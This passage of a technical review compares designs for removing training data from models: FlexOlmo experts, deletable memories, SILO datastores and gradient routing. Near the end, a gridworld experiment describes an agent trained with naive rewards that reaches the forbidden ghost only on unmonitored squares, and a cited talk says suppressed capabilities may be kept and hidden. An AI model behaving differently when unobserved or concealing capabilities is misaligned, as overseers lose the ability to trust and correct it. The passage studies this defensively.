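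Stacking creates a difficulty, because the maths row has only ever competed with the public row and never with, say, the news row. An expert may therefore claim tokens that would be better left to another owner's expert. Shi and colleagues add a negative number bᵢ to each owner's score, so that expert i outranks the public expert only when

rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_pub · x

With bᵢ = −0.5, an expert that leads the public one by 0.3 no longer outranks it, so each expert has to fit a token clearly better than the public expert does. The correction improved the result by about one point in the four-expert test.

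### How well the merged model performs

The full model has eight experts and uses four for each token, or 20 billion of its 37 billion weights, which implies a little over 4 billion weights per expert. The seven private datasets were news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit. Ai2 held all of them and simulated the separate owners.

Shi and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model on 31 tasks. It is unclear how they calculated this, since their average scores rise from 42.4 to 52.4, an increase of 24%. About half of that rise comes from maths (8.2 to 48.5) and coding (1.1 to 17.2), where the public model scored very low. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, the score rose from 55.9 to 60.4.

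The best of the other methods for merging separately trained models was Branch-Train-Merge, which runs several complete models and takes a weighted average of their predictions. It scored 47.6, and FlexOlmo's score was 10% higher in relative terms. An owner could leave a Branch-Train-Merge system just as easily, by taking their model out of the average. FlexOlmo's main advantage is therefore better performance, which Shi and colleagues attribute to its ability to combine different experts in different blocks.

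Keeping the data apart still reduces performance somewhat. In the four-expert test, a mixture-of-experts model trained jointly on all the data scored 51.5, against 47.8 for FlexOlmo. The joint model used twice as much training computation, and with equal computation and half the data it scored 46.3. Ai2's *Introducing FlexOlmo* describes the performance as very close to that of a model trained on all the data together, which is a generous description of a 3.7-point gap.

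### What happens when an owner leaves

To remove an owner's data, the operator deletes their expert from every block and their row from the router. Nobody has to retrain anything.

The public weights depend only on the public data, and each owner's expert and row depend only on the public model and that owner's data. So if owner 3 leaves, the remaining model is what Ai2 would have had if owner 3 had never joined. This is exact removal in the sense used for sharded training, provided that the operator also sets the remaining bias terms without using owner 3's data. DEMix cannot offer this for its original domains, because its shared weights were trained on all of them.

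When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks. This shows that the other experts still work without it, but it gives little evidence about whether the model forgot the news data. A judge model graded the articles for journalistic quality, coherence and fluency, and the public model already scored 76.0 out of 100, compared with 80.7 for the full FlexOlmo. A model could therefore score well without knowing anything from the news dataset. The case for removal depends much more on how the parts were trained than on this test.

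These methods remove everything learned from an owner's data at once, which may be too coarse. If one patient asks a hospital to delete her records, deleting the hospital's expert would also remove what the model learned from the hospital's other patients. To avoid that, the hospital would have to retrain its expert without her records, but the other owners wouldn't have to do anything.

### When deleting the expert isn't enough

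The argument fails if anyone trains the merged model further while the expert is still in it. Suppose the correct output is 10, owner 1's expert contributes 6 and owner 2's contributes 2. Finetuning owner 2's expert would push its contribution towards 4. Without owner 1's expert, the same finetuning would have pushed it towards 10, so the 4 depends on owner 1's data even after owner 1's expert is removed. A company that merges the experts and then finetunes the whole model to follow instructions would create this dependence throughout the model's weights. "NULLs: switching off individual sources in a language model" describes an attempt to keep sources separable under joint training.

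FlexOlmo's own recipe includes an optional step with a mild form of this problem. After merging, Ai2 can tune all the router rows together on 5 billion tokens of public text, some of it selected using private data. For each owner, a small classifier learns to tell the owner's documents from public ones, using 250,000 of each, and then picks the public documents most like the owner's. The tuning therefore adjusts the public row and the other owners' rows in response to each owner's expert and to documents chosen using that owner's data. If an owner leaves, deleting their row doesn't undo those adjustments.

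The leftover influence is likely to be small, because the remaining rows contain fewer than a million of the model's 37 billion parameters. Still, the guarantee of complete removal doesn't strictly apply to the version with the best score. Skipping the tuning lowers the average from 52.4 to 51.3, which seems a small loss for an owner who needs exact removal. Alternatively, the operator could keep a copy of the untuned rows and repeat the tuning without the departing owner's expert or selected documents.

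Deleting an expert also can't remove text that the public model or another owner's expert was trained on. In the preprint, Shi and colleagues describe the seven private datasets as designed to be disjoint from each other and from the public data. In the conference version, they claim only that the datasets are disjoint from each other. The weaker claim is safer, because the news and creative writing came from the same web collection as the public data, and a classifier separated them. Any news article that the classifier missed stayed in the public model's training data.

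A newspaper whose licence has expired might object to copies of its articles posted elsewhere. Overlap between datasets is a much bigger problem when the aim is to remove a dangerous capability.

### Whether the expert reveals the data

An owner who keeps their text private still shares weights trained on it. Shi and colleagues tried to extract training documents from those weights. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the maths dataset and generated ten 256-token continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original, based on the number of edits needed to turn one into the other.

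FlexOlmo with its maths expert reproduced 0.7% of the documents. An ordinary model finetuned on the maths data reproduced 1.6%. The public model, which had not trained on that data, reproduced 0.1%, apparently because some openings have only one natural continuation. To check the attack, the researchers tried it on a model that had gone through a small dataset 100 times, and the attack recovered 60%.

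Shi and colleagues consider these rates a likely upper bound because maths was their smallest private dataset and its expert trained on the data about three times over. But they list the Reddit dataset at 9.9 billion tokens, half the size of the maths dataset, so 50 billion tokens of training would have covered it about five times. An attacker who holds the weights could also switch off the other experts, which might raise the rate above 0.7%. For sensitive data, they recommend training the expert with differential privacy, but they did not measure how much this would reduce quality.

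The router row can leak information too. *MetaMoE* (2026) objects that FlexOlmo's rows give away the average embedding of the private data, which might show what an owner's documents are about. This is a little overstated, because the average is only the starting value and finetuning then changes the row. MetaMoE instead shares an average over N private documents and m public ones:

e = N/(N+m) · μ_private + m/(N+m) · μ_public

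An outsider can compute μ_public but can't recover μ_private without knowing N. The protection is fairly weak if the dataset's size is easy to guess, because someone who knows N and m can solve the equation for μ_private.

Ai2 says that contributors to FlexOlmo can deactivate their data at any time, but this only works if whoever runs the model cooperates. Ai2 published FlexOlmo's weights for download, so anyone with a copy can keep using an expert after its owner has withdrawn it.

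### Smaller experts and real data owners

An expert with 4 billion weights is a lot for an owner with modest resources to train and store. *FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces some of the full-size experts with low-rank adapters like those used in sharded finetuning. This cut the number of parameters by 67% and could also improve performance. Reasoning tasks worked best with larger adapters than factual knowledge tasks did.

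It is less clear how the approach works with real owners, whose datasets would be messier than Ai2's and might overlap in ways that nobody could check without sharing the data. Ai2's July 2025 announcement suggested uses in healthcare, government, finance and academia. It invited organisations with sensitive data to get in touch but did not name any that had already contributed an expert.

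## Models that keep training examples in a memory that can be deleted

Deleting an expert removes everything learned from one data owner. A much older method, nearest-neighbour classification, can remove a single record, because it stores its training examples unchanged and learns no weights from them. To label a new input, it finds the K most similar stored examples and takes their most common label.

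Suppose a clinic stores photographs of skin lesions, each with a doctor's diagnosis, and K is 3. The four photographs closest to a new one are a melanoma at distance 1.0, a harmless mole at 1.2, a melanoma at 1.5 and a mole at 1.6. Two of the nearest three are melanomas, so the classifier predicts melanoma. If the patient in the first photograph withdraws, the clinic deletes it and the mole at 1.6 becomes the third neighbour. Two of the nearest three are now moles, so the prediction changes to mole. The classifier would have made the same prediction if that patient had never contributed.

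Removal may stop being exact when a neural network computes the features used to measure distance. Practitioners usually compare images by such features rather than by raw pixels, because a change in lighting alters nearly every pixel. If the network that computes the features (the backbone) was trained on the deleted photograph, its weights may still hold information from it. This is the main objection to any design that combines a deletable memory with trained weights.

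### Attention over the training set

Zheng, Tai and Yeh (2026), in *Designing to Forget*, make the comparison itself learnable. They call the result a semi-parametric model, because its predictions depend on both learned weights and stored examples. Their image classifier uses a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, to turn the new image into a feature vector z and each stored image into a vector sᵢ. It then predicts

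ŷ = Σ αᵢ yᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ), q = W_q z and kᵢ = W_k sᵢ

where yᵢ is the label of stored image i and W_q and W_k are learned matrices. For example, if a cat scores 2 and two dogs score 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model gives "cat" a probability of 67%. Without the stored cat, it gives "dog" 100%.

During training, the model compares each image with 1,024 others drawn at random from the training set. The image itself is excluded because the model could otherwise copy its label. To delete an image later, the operator removes it from the stored set without changing any weights.

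Comparing every new image with all 1.28 million ImageNet photographs would be slow, so the main version averages the vectors of each class into one. It scored 67.1% on ImageNet, compared with 68.9% for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 66.9% for a nearest-neighbour vote on that network's features. On CIFAR-10 it scored 94.5%, against 94.9% for the ordinary network.

Zheng and colleagues then deleted one ImageNet class at a time, for ten classes, and compared the results with eight methods of unlearning after training. Deletion took less than a second, while retraining took about 75 hours. After deletion, the model's top prediction differed from the retrained model's on 14.6% of test images. The closest of the eight other methods, which updates the weights most important to the forget set, differed from its own retrained model on 25.7% and took almost as long as retraining. On CIFAR-10 the difference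 was smaller, 8.6% against 9.8%, and a plain nearest-neighbour vote did slightly better than both at 8.1%. Two retrained models would also disagree on some images, and without knowing how many, it is hard to tell how much of these gaps comes from the deleted class.

The model got every image of the deleted class wrong, as a retrained model would, but this is weak evidence about the weights because the model cannot output a label without its class average. An ordinary classifier could get the same result by removing the label from its possible outputs.

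Deleting random images is a better test, because the labels stay available. After half of CIFAR-10 was deleted, the model misclassified only about 5 of the 25,000 deleted images (0.02%), but 5.6% of the test images. A model retrained without the deleted images misclassified 4.9% of them. The backbone had been trained on the deleted images and apparently still retained information about them. Removing half the images in a class also probably changes the class average very little.

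Zheng and colleagues reply that accuracy on randomly deleted images isn't a meaningful measure, since a retrained model can also classify images it has never trained on. They prefer to compare predictions on test images, where their model disagreed with the retrained one on 7.8%, about the same as the best competing method. But this doesn't explain why their model did so much better on deleted images than on test images. They don't report a membership-inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a particular example was in its training data. Some results for their retrained baseline also look odd. With 10% of the images deleted, it misclassified only 0.18% of the deleted images, even though it supposedly never trained on them and got 6.1% of test images wrong.

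The same work includes an image generator, which shows how easily a network can learn to bypass its memory. The generator is a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step, and it uses stored images of the requested class to do this. With 50 stored images, it scored slightly better than an ordinary diffusion model on a standard measure of image quality but took 2.4 times as long. At first, however, the generator tended to ignore the stored images and rely on the class labels that came with them. After the stored dog images were deleted, a classifier still labeled about 84% of the images this version produced for "dog" as dogs. Shuffling the label codes at every training step, so that the code alone no longer identified the class, reduced this to 0.2%.

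The operator deletes cats from this generator by giving it images of another class, such as planes, whenever someone asks for a cat. The generator's weights were trained on the deleted cat images, so it may still be able to produce cats if someone supplies cat photographs again.

### A learned token for each image

In the semi-parametric model, shared weights compute everything in the memory, so the model has no separate place to learn the peculiarities of a single image. *Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) introduces MUNKEY (machine unlearning via key deletion), which provides such a place by giving each training image a memory entry with a key and a token. The key is a fixed list of numbers that a separate frozen encoder computes from the image, and it is used only to find the entry. The token is a list of 128 numbers that the model learns during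 training.

The backbone is a small vision transformer with 5.5 million weights, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens of text. During training, each image's token is an extra input alongside its patches. A training step on an image always updates the backbone and can also update that image's token, but never another image's. This is meant to make the backbone learn what the images have in common and each token learn what is particular to its image.

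A new image has no token of its own. The system computes its key, finds the four stored keys most similar to it and runs the backbone once with each of the four tokens. It then averages the outputs with the weights

wⱼ = exp(simⱼ / 0.07) / Σₗ exp(simₗ / 0.07)

where simⱼ is the similarity between the new key and stored key j. A neighbour with a similarity of 0.87 therefore counts about 2.7 times as much as one with 0.80.

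To teach the backbone to use other images' tokens, a fifth of the training steps replace the image's own token with an average of its neighbours' tokens. In other steps, a learned placeholder replaces either the token or the image patches, which stops the backbone from relying on only one of them. For CIFAR-10, training drops the token 30% of the time and the image 10% of the time. Training without the token works against removal, because the backbone then has to classify a training image without it, and memorising the image would help.

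The operator removes an image by deleting its key and token, which requires only the image's identifier and takes practically no time. On CIFAR-10, the methods that unlearn after training took 106 to 1,941 seconds, and retraining would take roughly five hours at the reported training speed. Predictions require more computation, however, because each one needs a pass through the encoder, which is much larger than the backbone, and then four through the backbone.

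### What stays in the backbone

Laguna and colleagues tested the system on three datasets of everyday objects (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet) and three of medical images (skin lesions, blood cells and bowel tissue). They deleted a random 10% of the training images and compared the result with a MUNKEY model retrained without them. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Its last column gives the probability, also in per cent, that a membership attack rates a random deleted image as more likely to be training data than a random unseen one, so 50 means the attack does no better than chance.

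| Dataset | Test images, after deletion | Deleted images, after deletion | Deleted images, retrained model | Membership attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 92.5 | 92.1 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.6 | 80.8 | 76.1 | 53.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 70.9 | 71.7 | 70.6 | 51.2 |
| Skin lesions (DermaMNIST) | 81.1 | 84.0 | 80.3 | 51.2 |
| Blood cells (BloodMNIST) | 97.7 | 99.5 | 97.2 | 50.7 |
| Bowel tissue (PathMNIST) | 98.8 | 99.95 | 98.8 | 50.8 |

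The main measure is the average gap from the retrained model over four scores: accuracy on test, retained and deleted images, and the attack score. On five datasets, MUNKEY had a smaller gap than all ten methods that unlearn after training. Its gap on CIFAR-100 was 2.15 points, against 7.12 for the next-best method, but its lead on blood cells was narrow, at 0.92 against 0.96. On bowel tissue, a method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the rest did slightly better than MUNKEY, at 0.50 against 0.52.

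This average obscures some evidence that the deleted images still influence the model. Two of its four scores are for test and retained images, and deletion hardly changes them. The accuracy on deleted images is more informative, because a model that had forgotten them should do about as well on them as on test images. On CIFAR-100, the model did 4 points better on the deleted images. On bowel tissue, it got about 5 of the 9,000 deleted images wrong, whereas the retrained model got about 110 wrong.

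Laguna and her co-authors point out that high accuracy on deleted images need not mean that removal failed, since similar images remain in the training set. But the retrained model was trained on those similar images too. A further experiment removed a whole CIFAR-10 class. The retrained model never gave the deleted label to an image of that class, but MUNKEY still gave it to 3.7% of them. No image of the class remained in the memory, so the label must have come from the trained weights.

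Laguna and colleagues say their architecture encourages the tokens to absorb what is specific to each image, but the backbone also trained on the forget set, and they don't claim a formal guarantee that the tokens absorb everything. Two of their experiments suggest that the tokens take over some memorisation from the backbone, but not all of it. When they used the fixed key as the extra input instead of a learned token, deletion failed almost completely, and the CIFAR-100 model still classified 99.5% of the deleted images correctly, against 74.8% for a retrained version. Increasing the token size from 64 to 256 numbers lowered accuracy on deleted skin images from 88.0% to 83.1%, while the retrained models stayed near 80%.

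They also tested the backbone by removing the memory and repeating the membership attack. The attack scored 51.0 on CIFAR-10 and 50.8 on skin lesions, and they conclude that the backbone keeps no measurable trace of the deleted images. This is weak evidence, because accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93% to 39% without the memory, and there may be little for an attack to detect in a network that performs that badly. They did not report this test for CIFAR-100, where the ordinary attack had found the strongest signal. They acknowledge that the attack used only the model's outputs, so it doesn't show what someone with access to the weights could recover.

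The frozen encoder may be another source of leftover influence. It was pretrained on ImageNet, which includes the Tiny ImageNet photographs at a higher resolution, and deleting a key doesn't change the encoder. Laguna and colleagues treat this as out of scope, but they also trained an encoder on a separate 20% of the data that nobody would later ask to delete. Removal worked about as well as before, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.3% to 76.4%, barely above the 75.5% of an ordinary network trained from scratch. Nearly all of MUNKEY's lead over that network therefore came from the pretrained encoder.

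This makes a plain nearest-neighbour vote on the same keys an attractive alternative for an operator who needs dependable removal and can accept lower accuracy. It scored 71.9% on CIFAR-100, 4.8 points below MUNKEY, and 91.1% on CIFAR-10, 1.6 points below. It trains no weights on either dataset, so deleting a stored image removes all its influence, apart from anything the encoder learned from it in pretraining.

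### Removable prompts

Hendrix, Carnemolla and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Forgettable Models*, store a short learned prompt for each class instead of an entry for each image. The prompt is a sequence of vectors that joins the image patches at the input of a frozen vision transformer. During training, the model gets the correct class's prompt mixed with prompts for other classes, and it learns to name the class. It also trains on inputs without the correct prompt, where it should give every class the same probability. The total loss is

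L = L_learn + λ · KL(prediction without the class's prompt ‖ uniform distribution)

where λ sets the strength of the second term. Removing the prompt for pneumonia should then leave the model unable to diagnose it, with no retraining.

Hendrix and colleagues ran experiments on medical images of blood cells, skin lesions and organs, and on recordings of city sounds. They removed one class, half the classes or all but one. They report near-random accuracy on the removed classes, high accuracy on the rest and resistance to membership-inference attacks.

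The backbone is frozen throughout, so it never trains on the forget set. The formal description calls the prompts the only trainable part, but the introduction says that low-rank adapters and the final classifier, which all classes share, also train. The second loss term may lead these shared parts to learn what pneumonia looks like, because the model has to withhold that diagnosis when the prompt is missing. This term has the same target as MaxEnt, the unlearning method that pushes predictions on forget text towards uniformity, and it raises the same doubt about whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden. An attacker with the weights might be able to restore the class by training a new prompt on a few images.

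Like FlexOlmo's experts, prompts are also too coarse for a single patient's request, because all the pneumonia patients helped to train the same one.

### Datastores for language models

None of these systems generates text. Laguna and colleagues leave language models to future work, because a designer would first have to decide what counts as one removable memory and how retrieved memories should affect the next word. Designers of earlier language models had already made both decisions by using a datastore, a collection of text that the model searches as it writes.

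The best-known example designed with removal in mind is SILO, which Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *SILO Language Models*. They trained the weights only on 228 billion tokens of public-domain and permissively licensed text, and put riskier material such as copyrighted books in the datastore. One version stores the model's hidden state at each position in a book, together with the token that came next. To predict a token, it looks up the most similar stored states and combines their next tokens with its own prediction:

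p(token) = λ · p_datastore(token) + (1 − λ) · p_model(token)

With λ = 0.3, if the datastore gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the model gives it 0.1, the combined probability is 0.34. If the publisher withdraws the book and the remaining neighbours give the token 0.1, the combined probability falls to 0.1.

SILO avoids the main objection because its weights never train on the datastore. Deleting a book from the datastore is as exact as deleting a photograph from the clinic's collection, unless the licensed text also quotes the book. The drawback is that the weights learn from a narrower range of text, so the model did poorly without the datastore on subjects that the licensed text didn't cover. Adding the datastore closed about 90% of the gap between SILO and a model trained on a broader collection.

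A more recent design moves individual facts into a database during pretraining. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) adds database lookups to the training text wherever it states a fact, such as a person's birthplace. The loss excludes the returned answers, so the model learns to look facts up, and training does little to make it memorise them. Deleting a database entry then removes the fact. On a benchmark of facts about invented authors, this made the model forget the chosen facts without harming its performance on the other facts.

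In this case, training does update the weights on text that contains the forget set, and leaves only the looked-up answers out of the loss. The model still reads each answer as context when it learns to predict the words that follow, so some trace of it could reach the weights. For example, a sentence about someone's childhood in Naples could help the model infer where she was born even after the entry for her birthplace is deleted.

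## Gradient routing: confining what is learned to chosen weights

Deleting a DEMix expert or a MUNKEY memory entry leaves behind shared weights that were also trained on the forget set. Gradient routing lets a designer choose which weights each piece of training data can change, while every prediction still uses the whole network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and tested it on image models, language models and a simple game-playing agent.

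### How the masks work

Gradient routing leaves the forward pass alone and changes only the backward pass. The designer gives each training example z a mask, with one number mⱼ(z) for each neuron j in a chosen layer. Every weight w that feeds neuron j then follows the rule

w ← w − β · mⱼ(z) · ∂L(z)/∂w

A mask value of 1 gives the ordinary update, and 0 stops the example from changing those weights.

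Suppose a layer has two neurons. Each multiplies the input by its own weight, and the network outputs the sum of the results. Both weights are 1 and the input is 2, so each neuron contributes 2 and the output is 4. The correct output is 6. With the loss ½(output − 6)², the gradient for each weight is (4 − 6) × 2 = −4. If the step size is 0.1, one step of ordinary training raises both weights to 1.4.

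Now suppose the example belongs to the forget set and its mask is (1, 0). Neuron 1's weight rises to 1.4 and neuron 2's stays at 1, so the output becomes 2.8 + 2 = 4.8. If an engineer later deletes neuron 1, neuron 2 still contributes 2, as it did before training on the example. After ordinary training, neuron 2 would have contributed 2.8, so some of the example's influence would have remained after neuron 1 was deleted.

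In its general form, the method puts a number α on every connection in the network. The gradient g at any point v then depends on the points u that v feeds:

g(v) = Σ α(v→u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v

If every α is 1, this is standard backpropagation. In practice, Cloud and colleagues mask only a few layers and use one mask for each class of data or kind of token, so the extra computation is negligible.

These masks apply to activations, which has two side effects. Earlier layers no longer get the part of the gradient that would have reached them through a masked neuron, and the weights that read the neuron's output can still change. (A later version masks the gradients of individual weights, as "Selective gradient masking: removal when labels are incomplete" explains.)

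### Splitting a code for handwritten digits

The simplest experiment used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image. Cloud and colleagues trained one on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a code of 32 numbers. Gradients from images of 0 to 4 reached the encoder only through the top half of the code, and gradients from images of 5 to 9 only through the bottom half. Penalties in the loss discouraged large values in the code and correlations between its halves.

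To check the split, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from the bottom half alone. Training this decoder did not affect the code, so the decoder could only use information that was already there. The table gives the decoder's average error per pixel.

| How the encoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| All digits, no routing or penalties | 0.08 | 0.09 |
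| All digits, penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Only 5–9, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Only 5–9, with a penalty on large values | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| All digits, routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |

With routing, the decoder produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. An encoder that had never trained on those digits still encoded them well, because the strokes in a 3 are much like those in an 8. Routing therefore went further than retraining without those digits, because it made half the code nearly useless for representing them.

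The split was somewhat artificial. Routing did not produce it without the penalties, and most other ways of dividing the digits gave less striking pictures. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a larger network on CIFAR-100, routing again separated the two halves, but classification accuracy fell significantly. Brief checks suggested that routing caused the drop, not the penalty.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

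Cloud and colleagues applied gradient routing to language models with a three-step procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA). They tested it on an eight-layer model with 28 million weights, trained on 400,000 simple children's stories that another language model had written. The forget set was every story containing "tree", "forest", "woodland" or one of their plurals, about a fifth of the total.

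The first step, Expand, adds 64 randomly initialised MLP neurons to each of the first five layers. The researchers later delete these neurons.

Route trains the whole model from scratch to predict the next token. On most tokens, all neurons learn normally. On tokens typical of the forget stories, the new neurons still learn normally, but the original neurons in those five layers get a smaller update or one in the opposite direction. For "tree", which never occurs in the retain set, the original neurons' mask value is −0.75. In the two-neuron example, this value would lower neuron 2's weight from 1 to 0.7, so neuron 2 would get worse at predicting the forget data while neuron 1 got better.

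For other tokens, the mask depends on how often they occur in forget stories relative to retain stories. "Bird" appears 73 times per 10,000 tokens in the forget set and 19 times in the retain set, so its mask value for the original neurons is about 0.27. "Mom" is more common in the retain set and has a value close to 1.

The Ablate stage deletes the added neurons. The researchers then finetune the model briefly on 64 retain stories, because deletion damages it. Two finetuning steps or fewer were usually enough.

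The added neurons also learn from the retain set, because only the original neurons' updates are reduced. Deleting them therefore removes some general skill along with what they learned from the forget set. The forget stories also still update the attention heads, the embeddings and the top three layers. Removal is therefore not exact, and ERA does not guarantee that the model will lose ability only on stories about trees.

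### How well the small model forgot trees

Cloud and colleagues compared ERA with data filtering, RMU (which scrambles activations after training), and a version of DEMix with one expert for forget stories and another for everything else. They trained at least five models in each setting. To test relearning, they finetuned the models on 64 forget stories and recorded the lowest forget loss.

When every forget story was labeled, data filtering resisted relearning best. RMU produced the highest forget loss immediately after removal, but relearning undid most of it. After adjusting for the general damage that ERA causes, ERA resisted relearning about as well as RMU. Applying RMU after ERA did better than either alone.

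The results changed when the researchers hid some of the labels and treated the unlabelled forget stories as retain stories. If half of the roughly 80,000 forget stories have no label, filtering leaves about 40,000 of them in the training set, which is enough for the model to learn about trees. ERA raised the forget loss more than filtering did at every level of partial labelling, both before and after relearning. Deleting the DEMix version's forget expert lowered the forget loss instead of raising it, because the other expert had trained on the unlabelled tree stories as well as the much larger retain set.

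ERA also raised the retain loss, and the loss grew with the amount of data routed. A control model that had the extra neurons and went through the same deletion and finetuning, but without routing, was hardly affected. So the routing caused both the forgetting and the higher retain loss. The method was also sensitive to the choice of tokens, layers and mask values, and routing to attention heads instead of MLP neurons hurt retain performance even more.

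The damage is easy to see in the stories. When Cloud and colleagues prompted a filtered model to continue a story about a big oak tree, it wrote fluently about a shiny character called Bob who goes shopping for thread, apparently treating the oak tree as a person. The ERA model wrote about birds, squirrels and branches in broken grammar. Even in a story that began with a kind girl named Lily, it wrote that the characters "found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy". It seems to have left out the word "tree".

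This raises the question of whether ERA removes knowledge or mostly teaches the original neurons not to produce certain words. The researchers suspected that, during training, the original neurons learn to make "tree" less likely while the added neurons learn to make it more likely. Their preliminary measurements are mildly reassuring, because the ERA model did worse than a filtered model on the forget tokens that they hadn't routed. But it did better than the filtered model on the routed tokens, so it retained some ability to predict when "tree" comes next.

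### Absorption

ERA works even with incomplete labels, which is surprising because unlabelled tree stories can freely change the original neurons. Cloud and colleagues conjecture that this is due to an effect they call absorption. Routing some forget data to a region creates features there that are useful for related data. These features are also active on unlabelled forget examples and help to predict them. This leaves less error to correct, so other weights learn less of the same thing from those examples.

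Suppose that, in the two-neuron example, labelled forget data has raised neuron 1's weight to 2. The neurons then contribute 4 and 2, which add up to the target of 6. If the same example appears again without a label, its mask allows both neurons to update, but neither changes because the error is already zero. Deleting neuron 1 therefore removes everything the network learned from the example.

DEMix would treat an unlabelled example as retain data and send it through neuron 2 alone. The output would be 2, the gradient would be −8, and neuron 2's weight would rise from 1 to 1.8. What neuron 1 has learned can't prevent this, because neuron 1 isn't part of the forward pass. Switching off a removable module whenever the input looks harmless may reduce the damage from deletion, but it carries the same risk that the rest of the network will learn from unlabelled forget examples.

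If absorption is real, labels don't have to be complete, which is an advantage that filtering lacks. A developer could label the texts most obviously about making pathogens and expect the model to store related knowledge from unlabelled texts in the same weights.

This illustration exaggerates the effect, however, because its unlabelled example is identical to the labelled ones. Real examples differ, and each can leave some error for other weights to reduce. The conjecture also includes no threshold for how similar two texts must be for one to be absorbed.

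One experiment suggests that the effect of routing can extend to related words. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights so that, in layers 6 to 18, it could learn to predict the token "California" only through the first number in its hidden state. Afterwards, the tokens most closely associated with that number included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, none of which the researchers had routed. Changing the number during generation made the model write about California in four of the five published samples.

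The same number also became associated with China, Japan and some fragments with no obvious connection to California, which is a problem for someone who wants to delete only knowledge of California. None of these experiments directly measured where unlabelled data was stored ("Selective gradient masking: removal when labels are incomplete" covers later measurements).

### Removing virology from a larger model

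Cloud and colleagues next tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million weights. They trained it on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text and roughly half of the hazardous biology papers that accompany Li and colleagues' benchmark. They routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA", "vaccine" and "cell", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers.

After deleting those neurons, they retrained the model on about 4 million tokens of web text to repair it. They then tested relearning by training it for 20 steps on two of the biology papers. The table gives the loss on held-out text at each stage, with the first column calculated from the reported changes.

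| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology papers | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Biology papers, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Deletion alone did more harm to the model's predictions on general text than on biology papers. After repair, however, the loss was 0.03 above its original value on general text and 0.18 above it on biology papers. The increase on biology papers was nearly as large when the 20 routed tokens were left out, so the model had also become worse at predicting other words in those papers.

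A reader objected that this comparison was unfair. The repair used millions of tokens of varied web text, but relearning repeated the same two papers, so performance on biology had much less chance to recover. The researchers agreed and retrained the model on 12 different samples of its original data mixture, which included biology papers. General loss returned almost to its value before deletion, but the forget loss remained about 0.1 nats above its value before deletion.

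A gap of 0.1 means that the typical probability of the right token was about 10% lower than before deletion. This is evidence that the deleted neurons did something specific to biology, but the effect is small if the goal is to remove dangerous knowledge. There was also no model trained on filtered data for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the knowledge that filtering could have kept out remained after deletion.

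### An agent that reaches for the wrong square

A behaviour may have no well-defined forget set. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trying actions and getting rewards, a supervisor can instead label what the model did. Cloud and colleagues built a small game to test whether labelling a few attempts is enough.

An agent moves around a five-by-five grid that contains a diamond and a ghost. Each attempt, called an episode, ends when the agent reaches either object or has taken 32 steps. The supervisor wants the agent to go to the diamond but can see which object it reached only if that object's square is monitored. The agent can see which squares are monitored, so it could learn to go to the diamond only when the supervisor can check.

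The obvious reward is −1 for reaching a monitored ghost and +1 for reaching a monitored diamond or any unmonitored square. An agent trained this way avoided monitored ghosts but went to an unmonitored ghost whenever that was closer than the diamond, as the rewards encouraged. Training only on episodes with a visible outcome also failed when fewer than 40% of squares were monitored, even after very long training, because those episodes aren't a random sample of what the agent will face.

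For gradient routing, the agent has two experts, one for the diamond and one for the ghost, and a gate that decides how much each contributes. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching either object, so it has no incentive to hide anything. When the supervisor sees which object the agent reached, only that object's expert learns from the episode, and the gate is trained to favour that expert. In unmonitored episodes, everything trains normally. After training, the researchers fix the gate so that only the diamond expert is active.

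With 5% of squares monitored, the agent performed about as well as agents trained by the other methods with 30%. It had some success even at 1%. It still walked into the ghost when the ghost was on the shortest path to the diamond, so its score stayed about 0.2 below that of an agent trained long enough with labels a real supervisor would not have.

The result depended on the trained gate as well as the masks. With routing but no trained gate, the experts specialised early in training but, on average, later lost that specialisation. The gate alone didn't work reliably either.

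*Gradient Routing*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for this approach on the grounds that training a model not to show a capability can lead it to keep the capability and hide it. Gradient routing instead lets the capability develop but controls where in the network it does so, so that an engineer can delete it later.

Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, such as finding the shortest path to a square, from a disposition, which determines whether the agent takes that path. Deleting a capability is difficult when useful tasks need it too, but the disposition to use it for harm may be easier to isolate. After deletion, the remaining parts may do badly in situations that the deleted part used to handle. Further training could fix that, but it could also restore the disposition. The gridworld avoids this problem because the diamond expert happens to work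 well alone.

### From proposals to reward hacking

The researchers later set out a broader research agenda for what they call selective modularity, which means imposing structure on a network only where safety requires it. They had already tried two improvements for language models. One was to mask the gradients of weights instead of activations, and the other was to train the model occasionally with the removable part switched off, so that it would suffer less when the part was deleted. The second can backfire if labels are incomplete, because the rest of the network may learn the forget data during those steps. (Training the parts together can also make them depend on each other, a criticism that "Memorization sinks: separating repeated text from general skill" takes up.)

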